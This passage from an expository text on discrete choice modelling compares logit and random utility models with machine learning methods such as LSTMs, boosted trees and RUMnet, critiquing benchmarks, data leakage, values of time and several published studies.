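A transformer is a network that uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the items in its input directly, whereas an LSTM passes a memory from step to step. By 2026, choice modellers were using transformers in two main ways. Some models apply attention to the options on a menu, and Zhang and colleagues list several published since 2023. Others are large language models, which are transformers trained on text. *Enhancing Travel Choice Modeling with Large Language Models* (2024) compares a language model with a logit and a deep network, using data on people who each made several trips. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) describes later studies in which language models predict travel choices across different sets of options, which a network with fixed outputs can't do. These models replace an LSTM only where the analyst also gives them the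 person's earlier choices.

The last step of a language model applies the same softmax to scores for the possible next words or word fragments, so we can again ask whether those scores are utilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to make their own choices between investments, rather than predict human ones, by answering with a single letter. They treat the scores as the observed utilities of a logit model. For models with public weights, they could read the scores directly instead of estimating them.

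The researchers still tested separately whether the scores behaved like stable utilities. The models nearly always ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were clearly worse. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change the gap between the other two. The order of preference was fairly stable, but the strength of preference, which is used to calculate a value of time, was not.

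## Evidence from surveys of travel choices

Most comparisons between random utility models and machine learning use travel surveys. Some surveys ask people to keep a diary of their trips, and others ask them to choose between hypothetical trips. Researchers typically compare how often the models correctly predict held-out choices, and only a few studies also check market shares or values of time.

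### A benchmark of 105 models

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison, in *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models in predicting travel behavior*. They tested 105 models from 12 families. Three were discrete choice models (a logit, a nested logit and a mixed logit), 15 were neural networks, and many of the others were built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a trip is longer than three kilometres. A random forest averages many trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. Boosting adds simple models, usually small trees, one at a time, and each corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

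The models predicted how people travelled in a US household survey, a London travel diary and a Singapore survey of hypothetical trips. In the US data they also predicted the purpose of each trip and the number of cars a household owned. The samples had roughly 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 observations. Some combinations of model and data were impossible or too slow to run, which left 1,394. The researchers ran each of these five times, holding out a different fifth of the data each time, for a total of 6,970 experiments. They also included 136 results from 35 earlier studies.

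On average, neural networks predicted 57.8 percent of held-out choices correctly, random forests and boosting about 57 percent, and discrete choice models 54.4 percent. The 2021 paper concludes that discrete choice models are only 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the best alternatives. A later version, *Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models for travel demand modeling* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023), also reports results for individual models, and discrete choice models trail the best of these by more. In predicting travel mode, a boosting method called LogitBoost averaged 63.7 percent accuracy across the three surveys, compared with 56.6 percent for the logit model.

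Part of that gap is unrelated to random utility. The benchmark also includes ordinary logistic regression, which has the same formula as the logit but is listed under a different family. One version scored 59.2 percent on the same task, more than a third of the way from the logit to the best model. That difference presumably comes from the variables the two models include and the way the software fits them.

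The benchmark is also a weak test of the mixed logit. Only the constants varied from person to person, so the model could not capture unrecorded differences in how people trade time against money. The researchers ran it only on samples of 1,000, because fitting it to 10,000 observations could take more than 10 hours. On those samples it scored an average of 52.6 percent, close to the logit's 52.7. The logit's overall average of 54.5 percent includes results from larger samples. Wang and colleagues expected richer versions of the mixed logit to do better, but even those might gain little when predicting the choices of people outside the training data, because the model then has to average over all the tastes such a person might have.

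Each of the 15 neural networks predicts a trip from the attributes recorded for that trip. None takes a sequence as input, so the benchmark can't show how an LSTM would compare.

### Why context seemed to matter more than the model

The two versions of the benchmark use the same experiments but emphasise different conclusions. The 2023 version reports that the data source, the number of options and other features of the context explain performance better than the type of model does. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 random pairs of experiments, recorded which experiment in each pair had the higher hit rate, and fitted a logit model to predict the winner. The logit gives each experiment a "utility" equal to the sum of an effect for the model's family and effects for its context. With the family effects alone, the logit predicted the winner correctly in 62 percent of pairs. Adding the context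 effects raised that to 83 percent.

However, if both experiments in a pair use the same survey, sample size and outcome, the context effects cancel out. They affect the comparison only when the contexts differ. For instance, a logit model tested in London will usually have a higher hit rate than a neural network tested in Singapore, because London's trips are much easier to predict. The result is a good reason not to compare hit rates from different surveys, but it doesn't mean that the choice of model is unimportant within one survey. Model rankings within each survey were fairly stable. LogitBoost came first in all three, and no discrete choice model ranked higher than 34th of 105.

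When applied to the 35 published studies, the same method gave an estimated effect of 1.91 for boosting relative to discrete choice models, or odds of nearly 7 to 1 that boosting does better in the same context. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the effect was 0.22, or odds of 1.25 to 1. They suspect publication bias, since authors and journals may prefer results in which machine learning wins. Many of the published studies also tested their models in a flawed way, which could produce the same pattern.

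### The same person's trips on both sides of the test

Suppose a survey respondent drives to work in the morning and home in the evening. The diary records two trips of the same length, with the same age and neighbourhood for the traveller. If an analyst splits the trips at random, the morning trip may end up in the training data and the evening trip in the test data. A flexible model can then predict the evening choice correctly by matching it to the morning trip, without having learned anything about how people weigh time against money.

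This is called data leakage. Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice prediction*, measured how common such matches are. They include return trips, repeated trips and trips that household members make together. When a random split holds out a tenth of the trips in Mobidrive, a six-week travel diary of 361 people, 96 percent of the held-out trips have a match in the training data made by the same mode. The figure is 65 percent in a six-day Dutch survey and 68 percent in the London survey, although the London diary lasts only one day.

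Grouped sampling fixes this by putting all of a person's or household's trips on the same side of the split. Hillel repeated the analyses of three published studies with both kinds of split. The table shows the percentage of test trips that each model predicted correctly.

| Survey and model | Trips split at random | People or households kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Mobidrive, random forest | 87.9 | 66.3 |
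| Mobidrive, logistic regression | 67.1 | 63.9 |
| Dutch survey, random forest | 91.4 | 58.3 |
| Dutch survey, boosted trees | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| Dutch survey, logistic regression | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| London, boosted trees | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| London, logistic regression | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Leakage added 33 points to the random forest's score on the Dutch survey and almost nothing to that of logistic regression, which has too few parameters to memorise individual travellers. The original Dutch study had increased the leakage by copying each public transport trip about six times to balance the four modes, so copies of the same trip could appear in both the training and test sets. Once Hillel kept each person's trips in the same set, the best model from each original study scored less than 3 points above logistic regression. Boosted trees, which had not been the best model in the original Dutch study,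 still scored 3.7 points above logistic regression on the Dutch survey.

Another problem with the Mobidrive study was that its models could use the recorded duration and cost of each trip, which nobody knows until the trip is over. Distance and duration together give the speed, which often reveals whether someone walked or drove. After Hillel removed these variables as well, the random forest scored 61.1 percent and logistic regression scored 58.2 percent.

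Leakage can also lead an analyst to choose a worse model. For London, Hillel tuned boosted trees once with each kind of split and tested both versions on the following year's survey. Their hit rates were almost the same, at 74.7 and 74.8 percent, but the version tuned on random splits had a log loss of 0.730, against 0.651 for the other. Logistic regression scored 0.693, so the leaky procedure had selected a model with worse probabilities than the simpler model it seemed to beat easily.

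All 13 studies that Hillel identified as using complete travel diaries split them into training and test data by trip. At least five of these are among the 35 studies in the literature data of Wang and colleagues, and tree-based methods performed best in all five. Splitting by trip may explain much of the gap between the published results and the benchmark's. The benchmark may also have leakage, because the researchers drew individual trips at random and describe no step that keeps a person's trips together. The Singapore survey has 11,613 answers from 2,003 people, so in a sample of 10,000 nearly every test answer comes from someone who also appears in the training data.

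Recurrent networks can legitimately use a commuter's earlier trips to predict the next one, but the test should then hold out later trips. A random split of trips measures neither how well a model predicts new people's choices nor how well it predicts a known person's later trips.

### Accuracy, market shares and values of time

In *A prediction and behavioural analysis of machine learning methods for modelling travel mode choice* (2023), Martín-Baos, López-Gómez and colleagues compared a logit with five machine learning methods on a small Swiss survey, the Dutch survey and the London survey. They kept each person's trips together and assessed more than accuracy. They left out the mixed logit, citing a 2021 finding by Rico Krueger and colleagues that it predicted new choices no better than a plain logit unless it could use the person's earlier choices.

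XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, correctly predicted 77.6 percent of the Swiss test choices, 69.8 percent of the Dutch ones and 74.7 percent of those in London. The logit's accuracy was 5.6, 3.9 and 2.2 percentage points lower. The logit also gave somewhat lower probabilities to the choices people made. In London, the geometric mean of these probabilities was 48.9 percent for the logit and 51.9 percent for XGBoost.

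A transport agency often cares more about the share of travellers who will use each mode than about each traveller's choice. Counting each trip as its most probable mode gives poor estimates of these shares. In the Dutch survey, one model Hillel tested assigned 5,494 trips to public transport, when people had made 9,300. Martín-Baos and colleagues instead added up each mode's probabilities across all trips, and nearly all their models agreed on the shares to within about one percentage point.

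The researchers also simulated 12 populations with known utilities to test the models' predictions after a change to one option. Each simulated person chose among three options with two attributes each. In half of the populations, the true utility was a weighted sum of the attributes, the form assumed in the logit. In the other half, it was a product of powers of the attributes. After training the models, the researchers raised both attributes of one option to make it more attractive, which pushed about half of the cases outside the range of the training data. The table gives the error in the predicted shares after the change, in percentage points per option, averaged separately for each kind of population.

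| Model | Utility is a weighted sum | Utility is a product |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| XGBoost | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Random forest | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Before the change, all four models were accurate to about half a point. The tree methods failed afterwards because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond the last threshold it tests. If the highest fare in the training data is 6 dollars, a tree treats a fare of 9 dollars like one of 6. The logit extrapolated very well when its utility function was right, but less well otherwise. The small neural network did well in both cases, so flexibility alone was not the problem.

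The random forest also gave poor estimates of the trade-off between the two attributes, which corresponds to a value of time. In one population with a true ratio of 1, its median estimate was 0.48, while the logit's was 0.99 and the neural network's 0.97. Yet the random forest's hit rate of 64.2 percent was only about 2 points below the logit's, so comparing hit rates alone would have missed nearly all of this difference.

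Nobody knows the true values of time for the Swiss and London travellers. The next table shows the median estimates, in francs per hour for the Swiss survey and pounds per hour for the London survey. An asterisk means that zero lies within the middle half of the individual values, so at least a quarter of them are zero or negative.

| Model | Swiss public transport | Swiss car | London public transport | London car |
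|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 12.1 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 41.6 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 7.3 | 22.8 | 17.5 | 49.1 |
| Neural network, several hidden layers | 4.6 | 30.3 | 12.0 | 50.9 |
| Random forest | 1.7* | 1.8* | 0.0* | −4.0* |
| XGBoost | 3.4* | 3.7* | 7.8* | −10.3* |

XGBoost gave the best predicted probabilities on all three surveys, but its values of time are unusable. A tree's predictions change in steps, so a small change in time or cost usually leaves the prediction unchanged and occasionally changes it a lot. The two tree methods gave no valid value of time for 40 to 57 percent of travellers, typically because the estimated effect of cost was zero.

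The neural networks did better because their curves have slopes everywhere. But even in results without an asterisk, up to a quarter of travellers may have a negative value. Most of these negative values probably reflect noise in the fitted curve, because such values changed a lot when Wang, Wang and Zhao retrained the same network on the same Singapore data, though some people do enjoy a long drive.

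The logit's values look sensible partly because analysts reject the ones that don't. In the Swiss data, the logit gave a negative value of time for car trips until Martín-Baos and colleagues added distance to the model. In the London data, they changed the specification again because including variables for fare discounts confused the estimated effect of public transport fares. These corrections were reasonable, but a plausible value is weak evidence for a model if the analyst would have revised the model after seeing an implausible one. The remaining differences between the models are large. For the time it takes to reach public transport in London, the logit's value is more than twice that of either neural network, and nothing in the survey shows which is closer to the truth.

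### Building random utility into flexible models

An analyst can also keep the flexible curves and require the model to obey random utility theory. Aouad and Désir's RUMnet assumes that options and people have features nobody recorded. Several small networks each generate one possible version of an option's hidden features, and several more do the same for people. Another network calculates utility from the recorded and hidden features. With five versions of each kind, there are 25 combinations. For each combination, the model adds a little Gumbel noise to the utilities and has the person pick the option with the highest total. It then averages the results across combinations.

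Aouad and Désir proved that a large enough RUMnet can approximate any random utility model that meets mild continuity conditions. A RUMnet can therefore account for the red bus/blue bus problem but, like every random utility model, it can't account for the decoy effect. On two real data sets, its accuracy was competitive with that of other methods, while random forests did worse in some settings. They suggest that random forests are less accurate when there are many products and attributes.

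In *RUM-NN*, the analyst chooses a distribution for the random parts of the utilities. The network draws many values from it, adds them to the observed utilities and records how often each option comes out highest. Training needs a smooth function, so the network replaces the strict comparison with a very sharp softmax. Because the analyst chooses the distribution, the network isn't limited to Gumbel noise, as a standard network is, and it can include correlations between options.

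In its linear form, *RUM-NN* estimates the same taste coefficients as a logit or a probit. In a test on simulated choices with normally distributed noise, it recovered the true coefficients of −1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 almost exactly. A logit gave −1.62, 0.81, 0.81 and 1.63, each about 1.6 times the true value. The paper counts this as a failure of the logit, but it is a difference of scale, and a value of time computed from the logit's coefficients would have been correct.

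The non-linear form replaces the weighted sum with a constrained neural network. On Swissmetro, a Swiss survey about a proposed high-speed train, it predicted between 70.6 and 72.2 percent of test choices correctly, depending on the noise distribution. An unconstrained network scored 70.7 percent and a logit 66.2. On the London data, the constrained networks scored about 67.4 percent, the unconstrained one 65.6 and the logit 64.2. The constraint therefore usually improved accuracy, and at worst lowered it by 0.1 percentage points. However, each Swissmetro respondent answered nine questions, and if answers from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, this leakage may have inflated the scores of all the flexible models.

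Four of these studies used the same London survey, and their hit rates show how much depends on the set-up.

| Analysis | Logit or logistic regression | Best flexible model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 69.2 | 76.6 | 7.4 |
| *RUM-NN* | 64.2 | 67.5 | 3.3 |
| Martín-Baos and colleagues | 72.5 | 74.7 | 2.2 |
| Hillel | 73.6 | 74.8 | 1.2 |

The simple model's score alone varies by more than 9 points, more than any gap between models within one study. The two analyses with the smallest gaps are also the two that kept households together and tested on a later year. An advantage of 1 or 2 points is therefore the most credible estimate for new travellers in London.

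Random utility theory allows people to prefer higher fares, so a non-linear RUMnet or *RUM-NN* can obey the theory and still give some travellers a negative value of time, meaning that they would pay extra for a slower trip. Preventing this requires a separate restriction on the shape of the curves, such as the penalty that Haj Yahia and colleagues use.

RUMBoost, which Nicolas Salvadé and Tim Hillel proposed in 2024, builds in both kinds of restriction. It replaces each coefficient of a logit with a set of boosted trees. The utility of the train, for example, might be the sum of one curve for time and another for fare. Each utility depends only on the option's own attributes, and the analyst can require the fare curve never to rise. Because the trees produce steps, Salvadé and Hillel fit smooth curves through them before calculating values of time. On the London data, the model predicted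 better than a conventional logit. A planner can also inspect the model by plotting each curve, which is hardly possible with the hidden features of a RUMnet.

### Forecasting the ridership of a new railway

None of these studies tested a forecast of real travel after a change, but a much older study did so with a random utility model. In the early 1970s, before the new BART railway was available to them, a team led by McFadden surveyed 771 commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area who could drive alone, share a car or take the bus. The team estimated logit models from their choices and applied the coefficients to BART's expected travel times and fares.

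The models predicted that 6.3 percent of the commuters would take BART to work, while the official forecast was 15 percent. The team contacted the commuters again after BART opened and found that 6.2 percent were using it.

The forecast matched the observed share more closely than the method could have guaranteed. The second survey reached 631 people, of whom only 39 took BART, so sampling error alone gives the observed share a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. The result clearly favours McFadden's forecast over the official one, but the survey was too small to distinguish a forecast of 6.3 percent from one of 5 or 7.5 percent. McFadden later acknowledged that the team had been lucky to come so close.

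Other parts of the forecast were less accurate. The model predicted that 55.8 percent would drive alone, and 59.9 percent did. Train, who worked on the project, writes in the textbook that an early version predicted twelve times as many people walking to BART stations as actually did. The team traced this error mainly to the neighbourhoods around the stations, where walking was a different experience from walking to a bus stop. The model also predicted the total number of riders much better than it identified who they would be. On average, it gave the people who took BART only a 29 percent probability of doing so.

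Like the forecast for the Mexican school subsidy, this forecast is still stronger evidence about tastes than a high hit rate on held-out trips. But the official forecasters did not use a discrete choice model, and the comparison did not include a neural network, so we can't conclude from it that a flexible model would have done worse.

A correct prediction of BART's share also does not confirm the estimated value of time. BART was a single new service with one set of fares and travel times. If it was faster than the bus but more expensive, a model that exaggerated the importance of both time and money could have predicted the same 6 percent.

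## Evidence from behaviour recorded over time

Most travel surveys cover a day of trips or a few questions per person. Sensors, booking systems and shop records can track the same people for weeks or years, and such data suit a recurrent network. In their dormitory study, Konstantakopoulos and colleagues compared logit models with an LSTM on records of this kind, and describe both as ways of estimating the occupants' utilities.

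### An energy game for students

The study took place in student housing at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The 72 occupants of the single rooms could join a game that rewarded them for using their lights, fans and air conditioning less. The game ran from 12 September to 3 December 2017 and again from 19 February to 6 May 2018. Air conditioning counted only in the second semester.

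Each room had two sensors, one near the desk light and one near the ceiling fan, which measured light, temperature, humidity and vibration. Simple thresholds on these readings determined whether each device was on or off. For example, the fan counted as on when its sensor vibrated enough. Occupants could check their usage, points and ranking on a website.

An occupant's points depended on how the day's use compared with that person's own average in the month before the game, with separate averages for weekdays and weekends. If $b$ is this baseline in minutes, $u$ is the day's use and $s$ is a multiplier for the device, then

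$$\text{points} = s\,\frac{b-u}{b}.$$

Suppose the multiplier is 100 and the baseline is 400 minutes. An occupant who has the light on for 300 minutes earns 25 points, and one who has it on for 500 minutes loses 25. Occupants with more points had a better chance of winning gift cards in a lottery held every two weeks.

### What the models had to work with

The researchers compared nine models that predicted, minute by minute, whether a device would be on. The models included ordinary logistic regression (a logit with two options), a random forest and the bidirectional LSTM. In one version of the task the models could use the room's sensor history, while in the other they had only the weather, the time, the academic calendar and the occupant's activity on the website.

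The LSTM differed from the simpler models in its input data as well as its structure. For the simpler models, the researchers selected 25 features that were informative about the device's state and did not overlap too much. Most devices were off 10 to 20 times as often as they were on, so the researchers also balanced the two states in these models' data by blending similar real "on" minutes into artificial ones. The LSTM received two-hour windows of unaltered data, because artificial minutes would have disrupted the order of events. The researchers list all available features as its inputs.

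They also tuned the simpler models on random splits of the minutes, but tuned the LSTM using a separate week. Leakage may therefore have worsened the simpler models' results, as it did for the boosted trees in Hillel's London test.

The final test for every model used the last two weeks of each semester, or 20,160 minutes per occupant. The published scores cover only two occupants per semester, one near the top of the game's ranking and one in the middle. The table gives the AUC for the higher-ranked occupant first.

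| Device | Logit, with history | Random forest, with history | LSTM, with history | Logit, no sensors | Random forest, no sensors | LSTM, no sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, ceiling fan | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| Autumn, ceiling light | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Autumn, desk light | – / 0.78 | – / 0.98 | – / 0.99 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.63 | – / 0.76 |
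| Spring, ceiling fan | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Spring, air conditioning | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Spring, ceiling light | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| Spring, desk light | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.62 / 0.83 |

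The autumn desk light has no scores for the top-ranked occupant, who never turned it on during the test weeks.

The LSTM beat the logit in all 26 comparisons, 13 with sensor history and 13 without. The random forest beat the LSTM twice, on the spring fan and ceiling light of the middle-ranked occupant, and tied with it once. Both wins were by 0.01, which means little in a test with so few separate decisions.

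With sensor history, the average AUC was 0.78 for the logit, 0.90 for the random forest and 0.94 for the LSTM. The forest treats each minute as a separate case and can use the past only through summary features, such as how long the device has run that day. It still achieved about 70 percent of the LSTM's improvement over the logit, so most of that improvement doesn't require a recurrent network. Some of the improvement may come from nonlinear effects and interactions that an analyst could add to a logit.

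Some of it may also come from the summary features. For autumn, the feature selection ranked the percentage of the day that the fan was in use as the best predictor of whether the fan was on. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues don't say whether this percentage covers only the day up to the current minute, as a valid forecast requires.

Without sensors, the averages were 0.63 for the logit, 0.59 for the forest and 0.72 for the LSTM. This is better evidence for the network, because it could no longer do well just by detecting that a device was already on. However, its input still included two hours of weather and website activity, and a recent website visit may indicate that the occupant is awake and in the room. The logit did not have this history, so it is unclear how it would have done with the same recent visits as extra attributes.

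### Repeating the last state

None of the nine models simply predicts that a device will stay as it was a minute earlier. This baseline matters because people leave fans and lights on for long stretches, and its performance is easy to estimate.

Give each minute a score of 1 if the fan was on in the minute before and 0 if it was off. The rule is wrong only in the first minute after each switch. If the fan runs for $m$ minutes a day and the occupant turns it on $k$ times, the rule misses $k$ of the $m$ minutes when the fan is on, and gives the wrong score to $k$ of the minutes when it is off. Its AUC is therefore

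$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{k}{m} + \frac{k}{1440-m}\right).$$

During the autumn game, the average participant's fan ran for 538 minutes on a weekday. The table also lists a device that ran for only 100 minutes, which is closer to the imbalance the researchers describe.

| Times turned on per day | AUC if on for 538 minutes | AUC if on for 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.979 |
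| 10 | 0.985 | 0.946 |
| 20 | 0.970 | 0.893 |

A rule with no parameters would match or beat the LSTM's average of 0.94 unless an occupant turned on a rarely used device more than ten times a day.

A logit that includes the last state as an attribute should do about as well as this rule. The logits in the study scored between 0.71 and 0.84 with sensor history, so they almost certainly lacked that attribute. The researchers report no logit with lagged actions, although lagged actions are the standard way to represent state dependence in a random utility model. Their results therefore don't show that an LSTM predicts better than a random utility model that can use the same history.

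The LSTM's scores of only 0.89 and 0.85 on the autumn ceiling lights are also puzzling, because it had the previous two hours of data. The recorded states may flicker when a sensor reading is close to its threshold, in which case all the models were partly predicting sensor noise. Or the network may have failed to learn the simple rule, perhaps because of its heavy dropout. Scoring the rule on the same data would help distinguish these explanations, since flicker would lower the rule's score too.

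A harder test would score predictions only at moments when something could plausibly change. For example, the models could predict whether a fan that is off at 8 o'clock will come on within the hour. Repeating the last state would be useless in this test, and a good score would show that a model had learned something about when people want a fan.

### Whether the scores are utilities

Konstantakopoulos and colleagues define an occupant's utility as the sum of one random utility per device. In practice, they trained classifiers to predict whether each device was on and judged them by AUC. They report no taste coefficients and do not estimate how many points would persuade someone to sleep without a fan. Their claim to have learned utilities therefore rests on how well the models predict, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

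The first problem is the one-minute time step. Suppose a fan runs for 538 minutes a day in four stretches. If it is on, it has a 99.3 percent chance of being on in the next minute, a score gap of 4.9 in favour of "on". If it is off, the chance is 0.4 percent, a gap of 5.4 in favour of "off". The occupant probably hardly thinks about the fan from one minute to the next, but reading these gaps as utilities would imply that the occupant strongly prefers a running fan at 9:00, turns it off, and strongly prefers a still one at 9:02. A dynamic model could explain the long stretches in both states by a small penalty for getting up to reach the switch, without any large change in taste.

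Rebalancing the data also changes the scores. If a device is off 15 times as often as it is on, balancing raises the probability of "on" from about 6 percent to 50 percent, which raises the average log odds by $\ln 15$, or 2.7. In a logit, most of this increase goes into the constant, so the order of the predictions and the AUC barely change, but the estimated difference in utility between on and off is wrong by 2.7 units. An analyst can correct for this, but the researchers describe no correction. The LSTM used unaltered data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the simpler models.

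Under the game's points formula, an occupant loses $s/b$ points for each extra minute of use. This rate is hard to use for estimating utility because it doesn't vary independently of people's habits and tastes. For a given person and device, it is the same every weekday and changes only at weekends, when people's schedules change too. Between people, it is lowest for those who used the device most before the game. An analyst who compared them could easily attribute heavy users' behaviour to the low rate when it reflects a strong taste for light. To measure what a point is worth to occupants, the researchers could have varied the multiplier at random from day to day.

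The researchers did have some independent evidence of what occupants wanted. In the spring semester, they surveyed occupants every two days about their satisfaction with the lighting, the temperature and the incentives. Each topic had two statements with opposite meanings, such as being satisfied with the day's lighting and finding it uncomfortable. The researchers used the answers only to check whether people responded consistently. Consistency was good for lighting, temperature and incentives (0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect) but poor for the questions about saving energy and the website.

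The surveys could have partly tested the inferred utilities. If a model had learned how much an occupant values a fan on a humid evening, it should predict lower satisfaction on humid evenings when that person left the fan off to earn points. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues did not compare such predictions with the survey answers, so no independent measure supports the utilities.

### Lower usage during the game

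Occupants used their devices much less during the game than in the month before it. On autumn weekdays, average desk light use fell from 402 to 158 minutes a day, or by 61 percent, while ceiling light use fell by only 6 percent. In spring, air conditioning use fell by 52 percent on weekdays and 80 percent at weekends.

The researchers call this comparison A/B testing, but they don't mention a group of rooms that did not play the game over the same period. The weather, exams or more weekends away from campus could have caused part of the change. Some of the numbers also look like copying errors. The weekend average for the fan before the game is 847.1 minutes in both semesters, and 412.3 minutes appears for both the ceiling light in autumn and the air conditioning in spring. Desk light use fell so much that the game probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

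Even a real saving would not support the utility estimates. The points depended on each person's earlier usage, not on any model's predictions, so the game would have worked just as well without a trained network.

### The 2019 follow-up

A second paper on the game, *Design, Benchmarking and Explainability Analysis of a Game-Theoretic Framework towards Energy Efficiency* (Konstantakopoulos, Das and colleagues, 2019), tries to explain the occupants' behaviour. Its prediction scores repeat the earlier figures for one autumn occupant and one spring occupant, so they add no new evidence. The paper concludes that the recurrent network outperformed all the others, but it leaves out the spring occupant for whom the random forest had beaten the LSTM.

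The new analysis sorts players into low, medium and high energy efficiency and examines one representative player from each group. It uses the graphical lasso to find pairs of variables that remain related after accounting for all the others, and Granger tests to check whether the past of one series improves predictions of another based on that other series' own past. Humidity helped predict fan use for the low- and medium-efficiency players ($p = 0.004$ and $0.008$) but not clearly for the high-efficiency player ($p = 0.12$). Evening hours helped predict the ceiling light for the first two players but not the third.

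The researchers take this to mean that the most efficient player was deliberately saving energy and ignoring the weather. That is possible, but with one person per group, the difference could come from anything particular to these three people, such as when they were in their rooms. A Granger test also doesn't establish a cause in the ordinary sense, and $p = 0.12$ is not evidence that humidity had no effect.

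A Granger test starts from a regression of the device's state on its own past. This is close to the baseline that the prediction results lack, but the follow-up does not report how well the regression predicts. It does acknowledge that the deep networks need a continuous feed of data and perform poorly when a sensor loses its connection.

### Flights and mailings

Sequence models can also take the list of available options as input, instead of a person's past behaviour. In *Deep Choice Model Using Pointer Networks for Airline Itinerary Prediction* (2018), Mottini and Rodrigo Acuna-Agost, at the travel technology company Amadeus, used a recurrent network to predict which flight a customer would book from a list of search results. The searches were anonymous, so the network had no earlier choices by the same customer. Its input sequence was the list of flights, which can contain up to 200 options.

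The network reads the flights one at a time in the order of the list. Let $h_j$ be its hidden state after reading flight $j$, and $h_n$ its state at the end of the list. It then calculates a summary $d$ of the whole list and an output score $v_j$ for each flight:

$$d = \tanh(W h_n + b), \qquad v_j = d \cdot (M h_j),$$

where $W$, $M$ and $b$ contain learned weights. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because every score depends on $d$, adding one flight can change the odds between two others, so the model does not have the logit's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also accepts lists of different lengths, unlike a network with one fixed output per option.

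Mottini reports that, on several measures, this network predicted bookings better than a logit and a model based on boosted trees. One measure was how often the customer booked the flight that the model rated most probable. The comparison used real bookings matched to search logs, which avoids the doubts about hypothetical choices. The logit was the plain version, with a weighted sum of attributes, so the result doesn't show how a nested or mixed logit would have done.

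The order of the list makes it harder to infer utilities from these scores. People may book a flight near the top because they never scroll to the bottom. A network that learns this will give the same flight a higher score in third place than in thirtieth, even though it is equally good in both. If the website sorts by price, the network may also fail to separate a preference for cheap flights from a habit of reading only the first few results. An analyst can add position to a logit as an attribute, although Mottini lists the inability to use the order of the options among the logit's weaknesses. Showing some customers the flights in random order would separate the effect of position from that of price in either model.

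In direct marketing, companies use a customer's past responses to predict the next one. Analysts usually summarise this history by hand, with features such as how recently and how often the customer has bought. *LSTM Response Models for Direct Marketing Analytics* (Sarkar and De Bruyn, 2021) compares an LSTM trained on the raw data with 271 hand-crafted models. The LSTM beat 269 of them, most by a wide margin.

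This is strong evidence that an LSTM can replace much of the work of designing features. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM beats a good analyst, because a company would use its best model rather than a typical one. But the best two of the 271 models may have done well on that test partly by luck, and nobody could have known in advance which two they would be.

Predicting who will respond to a mailing does not show what the mailing is worth to the customer. It does not show the mailing's effect either, since some customers would have bought anyway. Companies also tend to send more mail to people who have responded before, so more data of the same kind may not separate the effect of the mailing from the customer's taste, as with the personalised train discounts in Shin's analysis. To separate them, the company would have to choose some of the recipients at random.

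### Predicting tastes from personal characteristics

When a model has no earlier choices from a person, it can try to predict that person's tastes from age, income and other characteristics. Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, use machine learning for this part of a random utility model. In the fullest version, the utility of option $i$ for person $n$ is

$$V_{in} = g_{i0}(s_n) + \sum_m g_{im}(s_n)\, x_{inm},$$

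where $s_n$ is a list of the person's characteristics and $x_{inm}$ is an attribute such as time or cost. Boosted trees or a neural network learn the functions $g$. The first term is a personal constant for the option, and the others are personal taste coefficients. An analyst can still calculate each person's value of time, and can prevent the model from learning that people like higher fares.

Salvadé and Hillel tested several versions of their method on the London travel diary, which has 81,086 trips by 31,954 people. The best version, with personal constants and a separate curve for each attribute, had a log loss of 0.673, compared with 0.841 for a logit and 0.805 for unrestricted boosted trees. Neither benchmark had information about the traveller, such as whether they had a driving licence, so the improvement reflects both the new method and the extra information. Hillel's earlier logistic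 regression on the London data used travellers' characteristics and had a log loss of 0.693. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the extra information, although the tests may differ in detail.

These models also don't use earlier choices directly, even when the data contain several trips per person. They assign the same tastes to two people with the same recorded characteristics, even if one always cycles and the other always drives. The number of cars in a household does give the models some indirect information about the past, because it results from earlier choices. People who like driving are more likely to own a car, and owning one makes driving more convenient, so a high personal constant for driving may reflect a taste, a past decision or both.

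In a simulation with known personal constants, Salvadé and Hillel found that their two new models estimated these constants much more accurately than a mixed logit with normally distributed constants. For new people, the average error was about 0.04 for the new models and 0.11 for the mixed logit, which could only give each new person the population average. The simulation favours the new models because the true constants depended entirely on recorded characteristics. But it also shows that models can predict choices almost equally well and still differ widely in how accurately they estimate the constants, since the log loss was 1.343 and 1.344 for the new models and 1.349 for the mixed logit.

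### Repeated purchases of yogurt

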